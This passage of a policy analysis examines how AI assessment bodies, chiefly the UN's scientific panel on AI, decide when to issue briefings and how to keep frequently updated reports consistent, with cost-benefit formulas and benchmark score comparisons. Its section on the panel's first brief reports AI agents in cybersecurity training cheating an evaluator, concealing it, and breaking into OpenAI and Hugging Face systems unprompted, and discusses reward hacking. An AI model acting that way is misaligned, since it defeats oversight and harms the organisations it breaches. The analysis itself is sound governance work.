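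| Crossed threshold | The best AI system completes ten-hour tasks half the time | The answer may depend on how people measure it |
| Reversed finding | A study shows that attackers gain much more from AI than defenders | One study may be wrong |
| Government's request | Thirty member states ask for a briefing on AI in elections | Politicians choose the subject |

Whether a model crosses a threshold can depend on which tasks are counted, even though thresholds look like the most objective option. METR's estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 would have put it above a ten-hour threshold with all the tasks and below it without the public ones. The body could avoid this dispute by comparing the lower end of the uncertainty range with its threshold. Reversed findings are easiest to handle if the body has a standing evidence base, because the maintainer of each claim can write down beforehand what would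 change her mind.

The second choice is how much discretion to allow over what triggers a briefing. If a clerk applies a fixed rule, the body can't avoid an awkward subject, but it will miss events that nobody foresaw. A reasonable compromise is to apply a fixed rule to foreseeable events and let a minority of members, perhaps ten out of 40, call for a briefing on anything else.

The third choice should let the authors publish a two-page explanation when they conclude that an event changes nothing in the last report. Otherwise readers will take every briefing as a warning.

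### The Panel's first brief

In its July report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI promised briefs on "developments as they arise". The report did not say which developments count or how soon a brief must follow, and the Panel had not publicly decided either point when its first test came. The resolution that established the Panel allows briefs but sets no conditions for them.

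The development it chose was the breach of Hugging Face. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* places the events between May and July 2026. During cybersecurity training and tests at OpenAI, AI agents cheated an evaluator and attempted to conceal this. They also broke into some of the company's own systems and some of Hugging Face's, and took each step without human direction. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in the period investigators examined, according to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), a reprint of a UN News story.

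| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since OpenAI's disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its agents were responsible | 0 |
| 26 August | Detailed reports appear, including METR's | 36 |
| 21 September | The Panel publishes its brief | 62 |
| 23 September | Bengio addresses the UN Security Council | 64 |
| 9 October | The EU's scientific panel on AI holds a special meeting | 80 |

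The agents' activity began before the Panel released its preliminary report on 1 July, but the public did not yet know about it, so no trigger, however well written, could have led to a briefing at that point.

The Panel drew on disclosures by both companies, METR's independent investigation and wider research on agents that act against instructions. Critics had faulted the July report for relying on evidence from developers and sources close to them, and they could say the same of the brief. However, a company's account of its own failure is harder to dismiss as advertising than a good test score. The company still chooses what to reveal, so METR's investigation matters a great deal.

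In its brief, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI considers control lost when people can no longer reliably steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts on its own. It then distinguishes what the incident shows from what might happen with more capable agents.

The central argument starts by distinguishing two kinds of failure, in a passage quoted by the news site Common Dreams. In the first, an AI system gives a wrong answer because it lacks knowledge or misunderstands the request, and its developers can often fix this by making it more competent. The second is misalignment, in which a capable system consistently acts toward a goal that conflicts with what the user wants. Improving such a system's planning can make the problem worse, because the system becomes better at pursuing the wrong goal. The Panel places the Hugging Face breach in the second category because the agents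 pursued a goal that developers had not assigned, which was to cheat on an evaluation and conceal the evidence.

The Panel traces such goals to training. A system may learn to earn a high score without doing the task as intended (reward hacking) or to interfere with whatever produces the score (reward tampering). In its press release the Panel also gives a "default interpretation", that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. If poor security was the whole problem, OpenAI can fix it by isolating its tests properly, but if training produces agents that knowingly break safety instructions, better isolation only contains the problem until agents become good enough to defeat it. The incident fits both explanations, and the Panel relies on other observations of misaligned goals to support the more worrying one.

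The Panel does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, or when it might occur. To turn one incident into a rate, it would need to know how many comparable training runs and evaluations had passed without one, and the companies hold most of that information. The Panel also says that stopping these agents does not show that humans will keep control of more capable ones, and that the lack of a forecast is not evidence of safety. This seems right, but it gives little help to a minister deciding how much to spend on the problem. Without inventing a number, the Panel could have said whether its members now consider severe loss of control more likely than they did on 1 July, and described in words how much more likely.

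The brief also makes no recommendations. It reviews practices from fields such as aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity, including incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layered safeguards, and leaves the choice to governments. Many readers probably think otherwise, because the UN's own news service reported that the Panel had "called on Monday for AI safeguards to be adapted". That error is understandable, since the press release quotes a Panel member, Qinghua Lu, as saying that "we need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones". Two days later, the Panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, told the Security Council that it faced "an unprecedented threat" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*). Lu and Bengio were speaking for themselves, but few people will distinguish a panel's findings from its co-chair's opinions when they hear both in the same week.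 The Panel could help by keeping members' own views out of press releases for its briefs.

The Panel published the brief as an "advance unedited version" and promised to post updated versions at the same address, with the earlier ones listed below. The brief is therefore a small rolling text, with dated versions that officials can cite. On 30 September the page listed only the version of 21 September, and no revised version seems to have appeared since. The page gives the title in two slightly different forms, so citations should include the date. A revised version would be most useful if it recorded what changed and why, since the edits might only correct spelling or might withdraw a finding.

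### Whether the incident or the Assembly set the date

The brief came out 62 days after OpenAI's disclosure and 26 days after the detailed reports. This was on the eve of the General Assembly's general debate, as heads of government were arriving in New York, and the press release highlights this timing.

The Panel might have published on any of about 40 working days in the eight weeks after 26 August if the date had depended only on when the text was ready. It published on the one Monday when the most senior readers were in town, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. The word "unedited" suggests that the Panel hurried to meet that date, since it would have had time to edit if it had finished early. Most plausibly, the Panel chose the subject because of the incident, could analyse it properly because of the August reports, and chose the day because of the Assembly.

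There are good reasons to publish when readers are paying attention. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, says in Goldberg's *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation* that 135 countries mentioned AI in their speeches to the Assembly in September, up from close to 50 the year before. But if a body always waits for a large meeting, events no longer trigger its briefings. The second Global Dialogue is on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). A briefing on an incident on 1 October 2026 would have to wait 214 days for it.

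Diplomats can also change their calendar in response to events. Gill says that the AI incidents prompted the UN and Barbados to call a special summit on AI safety in November. The Panel met alongside the summit, according to *Noura Al Kaabi participates in Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety* (2026), a story by the Emirati state news agency WAM. The Center on International Cooperation wrote that month that the Panel "has started publishing thematic briefs", but the September brief still appeared to be the only one. Publishing each brief when it is ready, then presenting it at the next meeting, would serve both purposes.

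### Alerts to the EU's regulator

The European Union has its own scientific panel, which helps the European Commission's AI Office enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI. According to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the experts' work includes "alerting to systemic risks", which are, broadly, large-scale risks from the most capable models.

The UN Panel's briefings are for all governments, most of which have no authority over OpenAI. The EU experts' alerts go to an office that can request information from companies and has begun to take enforcement action, so an alert could be very short and still have an effect. It only has to give the regulator good enough reasons to look into a model, without explaining the whole subject or persuading the public.

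The EU's panel does not appear to have sent any alert by late November 2026, although the summer's events would have been an obvious reason to send one. The Commission had appointed the experts only in June. They held a special meeting on 9 October with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president, and afterwards contributed questions to the requests for information that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic. The office asked about every containment breach by a model, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed as a result.

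These questions may prove more valuable than an alert would have been. The Hugging Face breach was already public, so the regulator would have learned nothing new from an alert, whereas the answers could reveal incidents that nobody outside the companies knows about. But the special meeting came 80 days after OpenAI's disclosure. On 23 November, at its second regular meeting, the panel was still discussing the scope of its initial work on loss of control. Besides the power to send alerts, the experts evidently need a procedure for using it and a deadline for deciding.

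### Triggers with a quarterly backstop

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, April 2026), published before the breach, proposes a more complete rule. It calls for AI developers to report on the risks of models they use inside the company, often for weeks or months before release. For example, Anthropic used an early version of its Mythos Preview model internally from 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April. Models used only internally get little outside scrutiny.

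The law already requires reports of this kind in places. California requires large developers to report on internal risks every three months "or pursuant to another reasonable schedule", and New York has passed a nearly identical law. Delaney and colleagues add events that require a report sooner. Their rule relies on the idea of a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. The developer asks three questions:

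1. Is it using a system internally that poses a higher risk than anything it has released to the public? This may be because the system is more capable, has fewer safeguards, or has had a new kind of training that makes its aims harder to check. If not, the developer need not do anything beyond its ordinary legal duties.
2. Has anything invalidated the last safety case? A rise in any of the main risk factors would do so, and a significant, unforeseen incident should also prompt a new case. The developer then has 14 days to submit a full update, or a shorter one if only part of the argument has failed.
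3. Have three months passed since the last report? If so, the developer submits a quarterly report, which may largely repeat the previous one.

The quarterly report is a backstop because developers change their internal models constantly, and a series of small changes can add up to a much riskier system even if no single change would prompt a report.

In a hypothetical case, a developer begins using a more capable model internally on 1 March without a safety case for it, so it must report by 15 March. On 10 April it gives the model one extra tool, a minor change that can wait for the next quarterly report. On 2 May the model tries to copy files it has no permission to read. If the developer considers this a significant incident, it must submit a new safety case by 16 May. The three months then restart from that report, so if nothing else happens, the next one is due on 16 August instead of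 15 June. Developers with frequent reportable events might therefore never write a routine report, because each event would prompt an earlier one.

If this rule had applied to OpenAI from 21 July, the company would have owed its regulators a revised safety case by 4 August, 22 days before the detailed reports came out. In a safety case, the company only has to explain why it should be allowed to keep using the system. It can do so by describing new restrictions, before its investigators have a complete account of what went wrong.

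The risk factors that Delaney and colleagues use as triggers are whether a model has the means, motive and opportunity to cause harm. These are almost the same as the three conditions for loss of control that Bengio said were present in the Hugging Face breach. But the developers' rule requires a report when any one of them gets worse, whereas the Panel wrote its brief only after all three were present in a real system. An assessor could adopt the earlier trigger, so that a laboratory result showing a clear rise in agents' willingness to deceive their supervisors would lead to a brief before any break-in occurred.

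The 14-day deadline would be harder for the Panel to adopt, because a developer has its own records from the first day, while the Panel has to wait for others to publish. A brief due on 4 August would have relied almost entirely on what the companies chose to say in the first two weeks. Two deadlines would suit an outside body better. Within 14 days of an event, it could publish a page listing the established facts and the open questions. The full brief would follow within 30 days of the first independent investigation, a deadline the Panel's September brief would have met with four days to spare.

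| | UN Panel | EU scientific panel | Rule for developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | "Developments as they arise" | Systemic risks | A riskier internal system, a weakened safety case or a significant incident |
| Who decides | The Panel | The panel's experts | The developer |
| What followed or must follow | A brief after 62 days | Questions to two companies, after a meeting on day 80 | An updated report within 14 days |
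| If nothing happens | The annual report | Regular meetings | A report every three months |

### When a briefing is worth its cost

The simplest rule for deciding whether to issue a briefing compares its cost with the harm it might prevent. Let *p* be the probability that an event points to a real danger, *L* the loss that a briefing would avoid if the danger is real, and *C* the cost of the briefing. The body should issue it when

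$$pL > C, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{C}{L}$$

If a briefing costs 2 and would avoid a loss of 10, in the same unit, the threshold for issuing it is a 20% chance of the danger. The assessors don't need to think that the danger is likely.

*L* covers only the avoidable part of the loss. If a wave of break-ins would cost 100 and the briefing would persuade enough organisations to protect themselves to cut that cost by a tenth, *L* is 10. If everyone had already taken precautions, *L* would be 0, however great the danger. The threshold is very sensitive to such details, as a few variations on the example show.

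| Assumption | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Cost 2, avoidable loss 10 | 20% |
| Only half as much loss is avoidable, because half the readers ignore the briefing | 40% |
| A false alarm costs a further 3 in lost credibility | 38% |
| Avoidable loss halves every 30 days; briefing after 14 days | 28% |
| Avoidable loss halves every 30 days; briefing after 62 days | 84% |

The third row uses the formula (*C* + *F*)/(*L* + *F*), where *F* is the cost of a false alarm. The last two rows show why deadlines matter. If readers can prevent less as time passes, a late briefing is worthwhile only when the assessors are nearly certain.

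But waiting usually makes them more certain, and the basic rule leaves out that option. Suppose an investigation that will settle the matter is due in 36 days, the interval between OpenAI's disclosure and the August reports. If the body publishes at once, its expected gain is 10*p* − 2. If it waits, it will publish only if the danger proves real, and by then the avoidable loss will have fallen from 10 to about 4.4, so its expected gain is about 2.4*p*. The body should therefore publish at once if *p* is above about 26%, and otherwise wait for the investigation.

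If the avoidable loss didn't shrink over time, waiting would always be better unless the assessors were already certain, because it would lose nothing and avoid every false alarm. A fast briefing is therefore justified only when its readers could do something in the next few weeks that they couldn't do later. Other AI companies running similar tests in July probably could, but most governments could not. Governments are the UN Panel's main readers, so it was probably right to wait for METR's findings.

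These numbers are all hard to obtain. The Panel declined to estimate even the general probability of severe loss of control, and 40 experts seem unlikely to agree on *p* within a week of an incident. The formula is therefore more useful for writing a trigger than for judging an event afterwards. When the members draft the rule, they can ask whether a typical event it covers would clear the threshold, and adjust the wording if needed. A body that expects half its readers to do nothing should write a narrower trigger than one whose readers are ready to act.

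### Wording, selection and disclosure

A careful trigger for incidents might read, "an AI agent gained access to the systems of an organisation that had not agreed to it, and no human chose the target or the steps." The summer's Hugging Face breach meets this definition. An attack by an agent that a criminal told to target a particular bank does not, because a human chose the target. But the wording also excludes agents that compromise only their own developer's systems. The agents in the Hugging Face breach also compromised parts of OpenAI's systems, and if they had stopped there, they would not have triggered a briefing. The drafters could add a second trigger for agents that conceal their actions from their developer, but then they would have to define concealment.

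The rule by Delaney and colleagues also has gaps, because each developer must decide for itself whether a new model is "substantially" more capable and whether an incident was "significant". The company that judges most leniently will write the fewest reports. Quarterly reports reduce this problem, since the regulator will hear about the model within three months anyway.

Choosing which events to cover is a more political problem. The AI Office asked both Anthropic and OpenAI about loss-of-control incidents, so the Panel had other events to choose from, and it put OpenAI's name in the title. It may simply have picked the best-documented case. But a government that dislikes the Panel's work could suggest other motives, and the Panel has no published selection rule to cite in response. The problem will be worse when an incident involves a developer with close ties to a government, or when members'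 countries are at odds over it. Tony Oweke's warning for the Council on Foreign Relations about balancing science and politics applies to the choice of subjects as much as to the findings.

Triggers also favour sudden harms over gradual ones, because a break-in has a clear date, unlike a gradual loss of jobs among young workers or the slow spread of a biased system through a country's welfare offices. Gill told Goldberg that risks arise wherever people use AI without adequate safeguards or an understanding of local conditions, not only at the frontier. A body that issued briefings only in response to incidents would concentrate on a few companies in the United States and China. Scheduled reviews of slow-moving subjects, or briefings requested by the countries concerned, would correct for this.

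The Panel could answer many suspicions about how it selects events by keeping a public list of those its members considered, with a sentence on each one that did not lead to a brief. Releasing the list every quarter would be a simple safeguard. In a quiet quarter it might contain three near misses and no brief, but readers would at least know that the Panel had considered those events.

All of this depends on disclosure. The Panel found that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern, and a UN panel sees only what others make public. Regulators will often know sooner. As Delaney and colleagues note, California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but only 24 hours if people could soon die or be badly hurt. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. If regulators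 told the Panel only that they had received such a report, the Panel could start work without waiting for a company's announcement. Some regulators would refuse because the information is confidential or because they don't want to share it with experts from rival countries.

A trigger based on disclosure could even discourage companies from disclosing incidents. If each admission leads to a UN brief with the company's name in the title, a company that discovers a similar incident has one more reason to stay silent or report it late. The Panel can weaken that incentive by treating incidents revealed by journalists or victims the same way, and by stating in every brief when the developer learned of the incident and when it told the public.

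## What frequent updating costs in coherence and staff time

A body that publishes briefs, revised chapters and an annual report will have texts of different ages in circulation, and readers will combine them. An official preparing for the Global Dialogue in May 2027 might take a figure about AI agents from one, a finding about jobs from another and a definition from a third, so somebody has to make sure the texts are consistent. For an annual report, the writers do this once, just before publication, but when chapters change throughout the year they have to keep doing it.

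### Four ways the parts can fail to fit

Chapters updated at different times may cover evidence up to different dates. Suppose one team revises its chapter on AI agents in September 2026, and another last revised its chapter on safeguards in June. The agents chapter can describe the Hugging Face breach, while the safeguards chapter still states that agents have acted against instructions mainly in laboratories. Each chapter was correct when it was revised, but an official who reads only the safeguards chapter will underestimate the risk.

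Two parts may also give different figures for the same fact, which has already happened between the Report and the Panel.

Definitions can differ as well. In the October 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues defined an AI agent as a general-purpose AI that acts to achieve goals, "possibly using plans". The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI defines it as a computer system that can plan and act autonomously towards goals with the tools it has. A program that can only plan and make share trades is an agent under the Panel's definition but not the Report's, which covers only general-purpose AI. If two chapters counted "incidents involving agents", one under each definition, they would get different totals.

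Inconsistent wording about confidence causes more trouble, because readers rarely notice it. The October update cites a forecast by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that AI will "almost certainly" make cyberattacks more effective by 2027, and explains that the phrase means 95–100% confidence. It does not define its own phrases, such as "preliminary evidence" and "limited and contested", and its list of definitions includes "benchmark" and "control" but no degrees of confidence. One chapter team could use "limited" for a single small study while another uses it for ten conflicting studies.

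The fourth failure is that a set of accurate modules contains no overall judgment unless someone is assigned to write one. The first key update covered capabilities and the second covered safeguards. The press release for the second, carried by AAP, said that the number of AI companies adopting risk management frameworks had more than doubled in 2025, but that it was uncertain how well these work. Someone who read both updates would know that AI systems had become more capable and that safeguards had multiplied, but would have to guess whether the safeguards were keeping up. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI does make that judgment, warning on the web page for its July report that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities.

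### Conflicting scores on two tests

The clearest case of conflicting figures involves two tests, FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam. *Humanity's Last Exam (2025)* introduced the second, a set of 2,500 questions written by experts in dozens of subjects and meant to stay hard after AI systems had mastered the usual tests. Three documents give scores for the best AI systems on one or both tests.

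| | Bengio, Clare and Prunkl's article, October 2025 | First key update, October 2025 | Panel's report, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, first score | About 5%, "at the beginning of this year" | Under 5%, models released in early 2024 | 8%, 16 months before the latest score |
| Humanity's Last Exam, latest score | About 25% | About 26%, August 2025 | 45% |
| FrontierMath, first score | About 10%, beginning of 2025 | Not given | 19%, January 2025 |
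| FrontierMath, latest score | About 25% | Not given | 88%, 2026 |

The 5% and the 8% probably describe different models. The update gives the low score for models released in early 2024. In the article, which came out the same day and shares its lead writers, Bengio and colleagues give about the same score for early 2025. Experts had only just published the exam then, so the article may be using the date the models were tested, while the update uses the date they were released. By early 2025 newer models were already doing better. TechRadar's *OpenAI's Deep Research smashes records for the world's hardest AI exam* reported 9.4% for the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 on the text-only questions, 13% for OpenAI's o3-mini at its higher setting, and 26.6% for OpenAI's Deep Research, which had the advantage of web search. An "early 2025" score could therefore be anything from under 5% to almost 27%,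 depending on the model, the questions and the tools, and the Panel doesn't name the model behind its 8%.

*Humanity's Last Exam* was fixed at 2,500 questions in April 2025, after its organisers removed faulty questions and others that a model could answer by searching the web. Scores on the final set were similar to the earlier ones, according to the notes on Scale AI's leaderboard for the exam, so the change in questions explains little here.

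The gap on FrontierMath most likely comes from a change in the test. The article could only have used the original version. Elliot Glazer, the lead mathematician at Epoch AI, which runs the test, wrote on LessWrong that o3-mini had scored 11% in Epoch's run, which is probably the article's "about 10%". Figures conflicted even then, because OpenAI had announced scores of 25% or more. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists possible reasons for the difference, which are that OpenAI may have used more computing power, better supporting software, or a set of 180 problems where Epoch used 290.

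In May 2026 Epoch announced that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the FrontierMath problems (*Epoch AI's FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*). It released a corrected version on 12 June, 19 days before the Panel released its report. Epoch corrected 123 of the 300 problems in the main set and removed five (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, 2026). If a model got no credit on the faulty problems, it could score at most 57% on the old version by solving the other 172, so the Panel's 88% almost certainly comes from the new one.

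The 19% probably does too. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a digest of Epoch's posts, reports that Epoch retested a selection of models, that scores rose, and that the ranking of models stayed broadly similar. A rough calculation shows that the corrections are large enough to explain the gap. A score of 11% on the old set of 300 is 33 problems, which is 19% of the 172 sound problems if all 33 were among them. The exact match is partly luck, since some of the errors may not have affected the scoring.

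Someone reading the documents in order would see the score rise from 25% in October 2025 to 88% in July 2026, a gain of 63 points in nine months. By the same rough calculation, the October score would have been about 44% on the corrected problems, so the real gain was nearer 44 points. That is still very fast, but about a third of the apparent gain came from corrections to the test.

A reader would need five facts to see this:

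- the model
- the version of the test, and which part of it
- whether the date is that of the model's release or of the test run
- who ran the test, and with what tools
- when the writers took the number from its source

One sentence under the Panel's figure could have covered most of them, for example: "Epoch AI's scores on version 2 (June 2026); not comparable with scores published before then." The Panel's reference for FrontierMath gives Epoch's general benchmarks page and the year 2026, but no version or retrieval date. The Panel's chart of the scores has two end dates, April 2026 in one heading and May 2026 in the other.

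Personal links between the two bodies did not prevent any of this. Besides Bengio, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, both senior advisers to the October update, are members of the Panel.

### How the checking grows

To check two chapters against each other, an editor reads them side by side and looks for facts they share, terms they both use and conclusions in one that depend on the other. With *n* chapters, the number of pairs is

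$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

so ten chapters have 45 pairs, and a single annual edition needs 45 checks. If the teams revise their chapters at different times, each revision has to be checked against the other nine. With *k* revisions of each chapter a year, the total is

$$k\,n\,(n-1)$$

Revising ten chapters quarterly means 40 revisions and 360 checks a year, eight times as many checks as the annual edition needs. If all ten chapters came out together each quarter, the editor would need 180 checks, four times the annual number. Publishing them at different times doubles that, because she compares each pair of chapters once when the first changes and again when the second does.

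The Panel's seven areas form 21 pairs. If each working group revised its text twice a year, the same formula would give a modest 84 checks a year.

If a check takes two hours, 360 checks take 720 hours, or 18 working weeks, which one full-time editor could manage with time to spare. But if one check in ten turns up a conflict, she has 36 a year to settle instead of four or five. Each conflict needs one expert from each chapter, and if it takes each of them a day, experts who have other jobs will spend a total of 72 days a year on conflicts.

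A correction in one chapter can also force a change in another, which then needs its own checks. If every four revisions lead on average to one more, the 40 planned revisions become about 53 and the checks rise to 480. If every two lead to one more, there are 80 revisions and 720 checks. Editors can limit this by holding small knock-on changes until the affected chapter's next scheduled revision, but the two chapters will then disagree for a few weeks.

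| Arrangement | Revisions a year | Checks a year |
|---|---|---|
| One annual edition | 10 | 45 |
| All chapters together, every quarter | 40 | 180 |
| Each chapter every quarter, at different times | 40 | 360 |
| The same, but each chapter shares claims with only three others | 40 | 120 |
| The same, with all shared facts in one record | 40 | 40 |

The last two rows show how to avoid most of the work. A chapter on AI in farming has little in common with one on cyberattacks, so if each team lists the chapters it draws on, the editor can skip the rest. If every chapter takes its shared figures from a standing evidence base, she only has to compare each revised chapter with that record. This would catch a figure given as 10% that should be 19%, but not two teams interpreting the same figure differently, so she would still need to read some whole chapters side by side.

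### An annual snapshot

The simplest remedy is to require full agreement between chapters only once a year. The teams revise their chapters whenever they need to, and on a fixed date the editor freezes the whole text, does the 45 checks and publishes a dated copy. Governments cite that copy, and anyone who wants the newest evidence reads the current chapters, which carry a warning that they may not yet match one another. With the 40 checks against a shared record, the total is 85 checks a year, less than twice the 45 needed for one annual edition.

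Humanity's Last Exam now has the same arrangement. Its set of 2,500 questions has stayed fixed since April 2025, although the research organisation FutureHouse judged about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers likely to be wrong, in an analysis that Bengio and colleagues cite in the October update. The Center for AI Safety also maintains a continually corrected version, HLE-Rolling, whose latest release, on 17 September 2026, replaced some easy questions with harder ones (Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*). Old scores on the fixed set remain comparable, though the set still contains errors, and researchers have a better test to move to. But a model could score lower on the rolling version than on the fixed one even if it is no less capable, so a chapter must name the version it quotes.

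For the May 2027 Dialogue, the Panel could stop revisions at the start of March, settle conflicts that month and leave April for translation. It would need that time, since translations of the first edition's executive summary followed 20 days after the UK government (2025) published the Report on 29 January 2025. A yearly snapshot needs translating once, whereas chapters that change every quarter would either need translating 40 times a year or leave some readers with older text than others, adding a fifth kind of incoherence, between languages.

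A fixed text is less useful if its sources keep changing. A reader who follows the Panel's reference for FrontierMath today will find whatever Epoch has published since. Our World in Data, which republishes Epoch's scores as charts, keeps dated copies. Its *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) was archived on 17 April 2026, eight weeks before the corrected version of the test, so a researcher can still look up the old scores. The full citation on that page includes the archive date. The short form, "Epoch AI (2026)" with a note on processing, would look the same for a chart made after the correction. An assessor should use the full citation and keep her own copy.

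The Panel seems to accept the principle, writing that in a field moving this fast, "any snapshot requires a commitment to revision". The drawback is that two official texts will differ for most of the year. A minister may quote the snapshot while her adviser quotes the newer chapter, and journalists will ask which is right. Each changed passage should therefore carry a note giving the snapshot's wording and the reason for the change.

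### Dates, terms and logs

Dating each claim takes little work, and it works well where the test has stayed the same. For GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl reported scores of 75% in December 2024 and 85% in October 2025. The Panel reported 36% in 2023 and around 95% for the best models in 2026. These four scores from two bodies fit on one rising line because each has a date and nobody had rewritten the questions. For FrontierMath a date was not enough, since the 10% and the 19% both refer to the start of 2025.

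Shared terms take little work to write down and more to change. If the Panel changed its definition of "agent" mid-year, the editor would have to recheck every chapter that uses the word, so changes to the glossary should wait for the annual snapshot. The same applies to a confidence scale. The Report and the Panel could share a glossary without merging anything else, and where their definitions differ, each could print both.

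Change logs help only if readers can find the changes that matter. In the ten weeks from 13 November 2025, Epoch gave FrontierMath five new version numbers. Two recorded updates to the software that runs the test. A third came with a tenfold increase in how much text a model could produce while working on a problem. Epoch reran only a selection of recent, strong models under the new limit, so later scores were not strictly comparable with all the earlier ones. An assessment's log should mark the entries that alter a conclusion and list the rest separately for specialists.

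Updating a log also doesn't correct documents that others have already published. Epoch's log records its correction fully, but the October article still gives 10% and 25%, and nobody is responsible for adding a note to it. If a shared record lists the reports that have used it, its maintainer could at least notify their publishers when a figure changes.

### One editor for all the parts

A single editor with authority over every chapter could enforce all of this. The editor would choose which figure to use when two teams disagree, send back a chapter that uses a term differently from the others, and write the overall judgement that no chapter team will write. The Report's Chair already has this authority, since the Chair has ultimate responsibility for the text.

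The slip over the 5% shows that authority is not enough. The same three people led the work on the update and signed the article, yet the two documents gave different dates for what seems to be the same score. Probably nobody had compared them line by line in a busy week. Editing has to be someone's job, with time set aside for it. At forty revisions a year, or one every nine days, an editor who needs three days for each, including the checks, would spend 120 days a year on them, more than half of her working time. A Chair who is also a professor and a co-chair of the UN's Panel can't do that himself, so he would have to appoint someone and back her decisions.

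The editor should also maintain a short overview, perhaps two pages, that answers questions spanning several chapters, such as whether safeguards are keeping up. Every revision would need to be checked against it, adding 40 checks a year, most of which would change nothing. She can require every chapter to use version 2 of a test, but she should not settle disputed findings. If the experts on jobs and the experts on agents disagree about what the evidence means, she should print the disagreement.

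### Staff time and staying power

Medicine has more experience with frequent updating than any other field. Teams that write "living" reviews typically search databases for new trials every month and add what they find. Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical research, piloted the method, and guideline panels used it during the COVID-19 pandemic.

Searching for new studies takes about the same time every month, even if nothing new has appeared, while judging studies and revising the text takes time only when there are relevant studies. If a search takes two days and each relevant study takes three, a medical review with four new trials a year needs 24 days of searching and 12 of judging and revising, or 36 in total. A chapter on AI agents with 40 relevant studies a year needs the same 24 days of searching but 120 of judging and revising, or 144 in total. Software that halved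 the search time would save a third of the total time on the medical review but only a twelfth on the AI chapter.

The three days are probably too few for AI. In medicine the question usually stays the same, such as whether a drug reduces deaths among hospital patients. Most trials of COVID-19 drugs counted deaths over about the same period, so reviewers could combine the results, and each new trial made the answer more precise. Two studies of AI agents may test different models on different tasks with different supporting software, and companies may have withdrawn the first study's model by the time the second study appears. The assessor has to work out whether the results conflict. Much of the evidence also comes from company documents, which haven't been peer reviewed and aren't indexed in databases like those used in medicine.

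Medical reviewers are usually advised to keep a review living, meaning continually updated, only while the question matters to decisions, the answer is uncertain and new studies are likely to change it. This advice carries over well to AI risk assessment. A chapter on AI agents easily meets all three conditions, but one on a harm that everybody already accepts does not. The advice also implies that updating should end when the conditions no longer hold, so a body that starts a frequently updated chapter should say at the outset what would make it stop.

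Relying on volunteers makes frequent updates harder to staff. A volunteer who gives one day a month contributes 12 days a year, so the medical review in the example needs three volunteers and the AI chapter needs twelve, about twice as many as the Panel has for each of its areas. A pandemic also gives doctors and governments a strong reason to put in extra work for a year or two, while an AI assessment would have to continue without that incentive.

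Even the Report's short updates needed a good deal of support. The October update lists 14 people in the secretariat besides the writers, plus a copy-editor and someone who checked and formatted the citations, though many of them were presumably also preparing the 2026 edition. The UK government pays for part of that secretariat under an arrangement that lasts until participating countries agree on a permanent home for it. This temporary arrangement is a weak basis for promising to update ten chapters every quarter for years.

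Epoch's correction of FrontierMath gives some idea of how much work a single figure can take. Epoch used AI to help find the errors and released the corrected version 32 days after its public notice. The first new scores did not include Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT Pro models, so for a while the corrected table lacked some of the strongest systems.

Updating schemes tend to fade gradually. MIT's repository planned four updates in 2025 and listed two, and a volunteer team might also fall behind without deciding to. A lapsed scheme does more harm than an annual report because readers can see how old an annual report is, while a page described as continually updated looks current long after its authors have stopped. Each chapter should show the date when someone last checked it, even if nothing changed. If nobody has checked a chapter for twice the promised interval, the secretariat should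 mark it as unmaintained and leave the last snapshot as the version to cite.

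## What frequent updating costs in consensus

Getting experts or governments to agree with what a report says takes time, and how much depends on who has to agree. An editor with enough time can make ten chapters consistent with one another, but she can't make 40 experts or 195 governments agree with them.

### Whose agreement each body seeks

"Consensus" can mean agreement within any of three groups. Authors may agree on the text they sign, outside advisers who only comment on drafts may agree that it is sound, and governments may approve it before publication.

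The Report's Chair seeks agreement among the advisers whom states nominate but can publish without it. The advisers don't commit their governments to anything, but the UK government says they are supposed to "share and promote" the findings at home, so it helps if they agree with the text. Ireland's representative used the advisers' right to record dissent in the 2024 interim version, noting a concern that its general tone was "excessively negative", according to Pouget and colleagues.

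The Panel seeks agreement only among its 40 authors. The press release for its September brief, the UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), states that the brief's findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". The members' agreement is also fairly loose. The July report notes that "no member endorses every point", so the members accepted the document as a whole.

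The climate panel goes furthest. Its experts write the assessment, but representatives of 195 governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line.

| | Authors | Outside advisers | Governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Report | Write the text under a Chair, who has the final say | The Chair seeks their consensus but can publish without it | Nominate advisers |
| The Panel | All 40 must broadly agree | The Panel may consult them informally | Appoint the members |
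| The IPCC | Assess the evidence and draft the reports | Comment on drafts | Help to choose the questions, review drafts and approve the summary |

### How speed strains each kind

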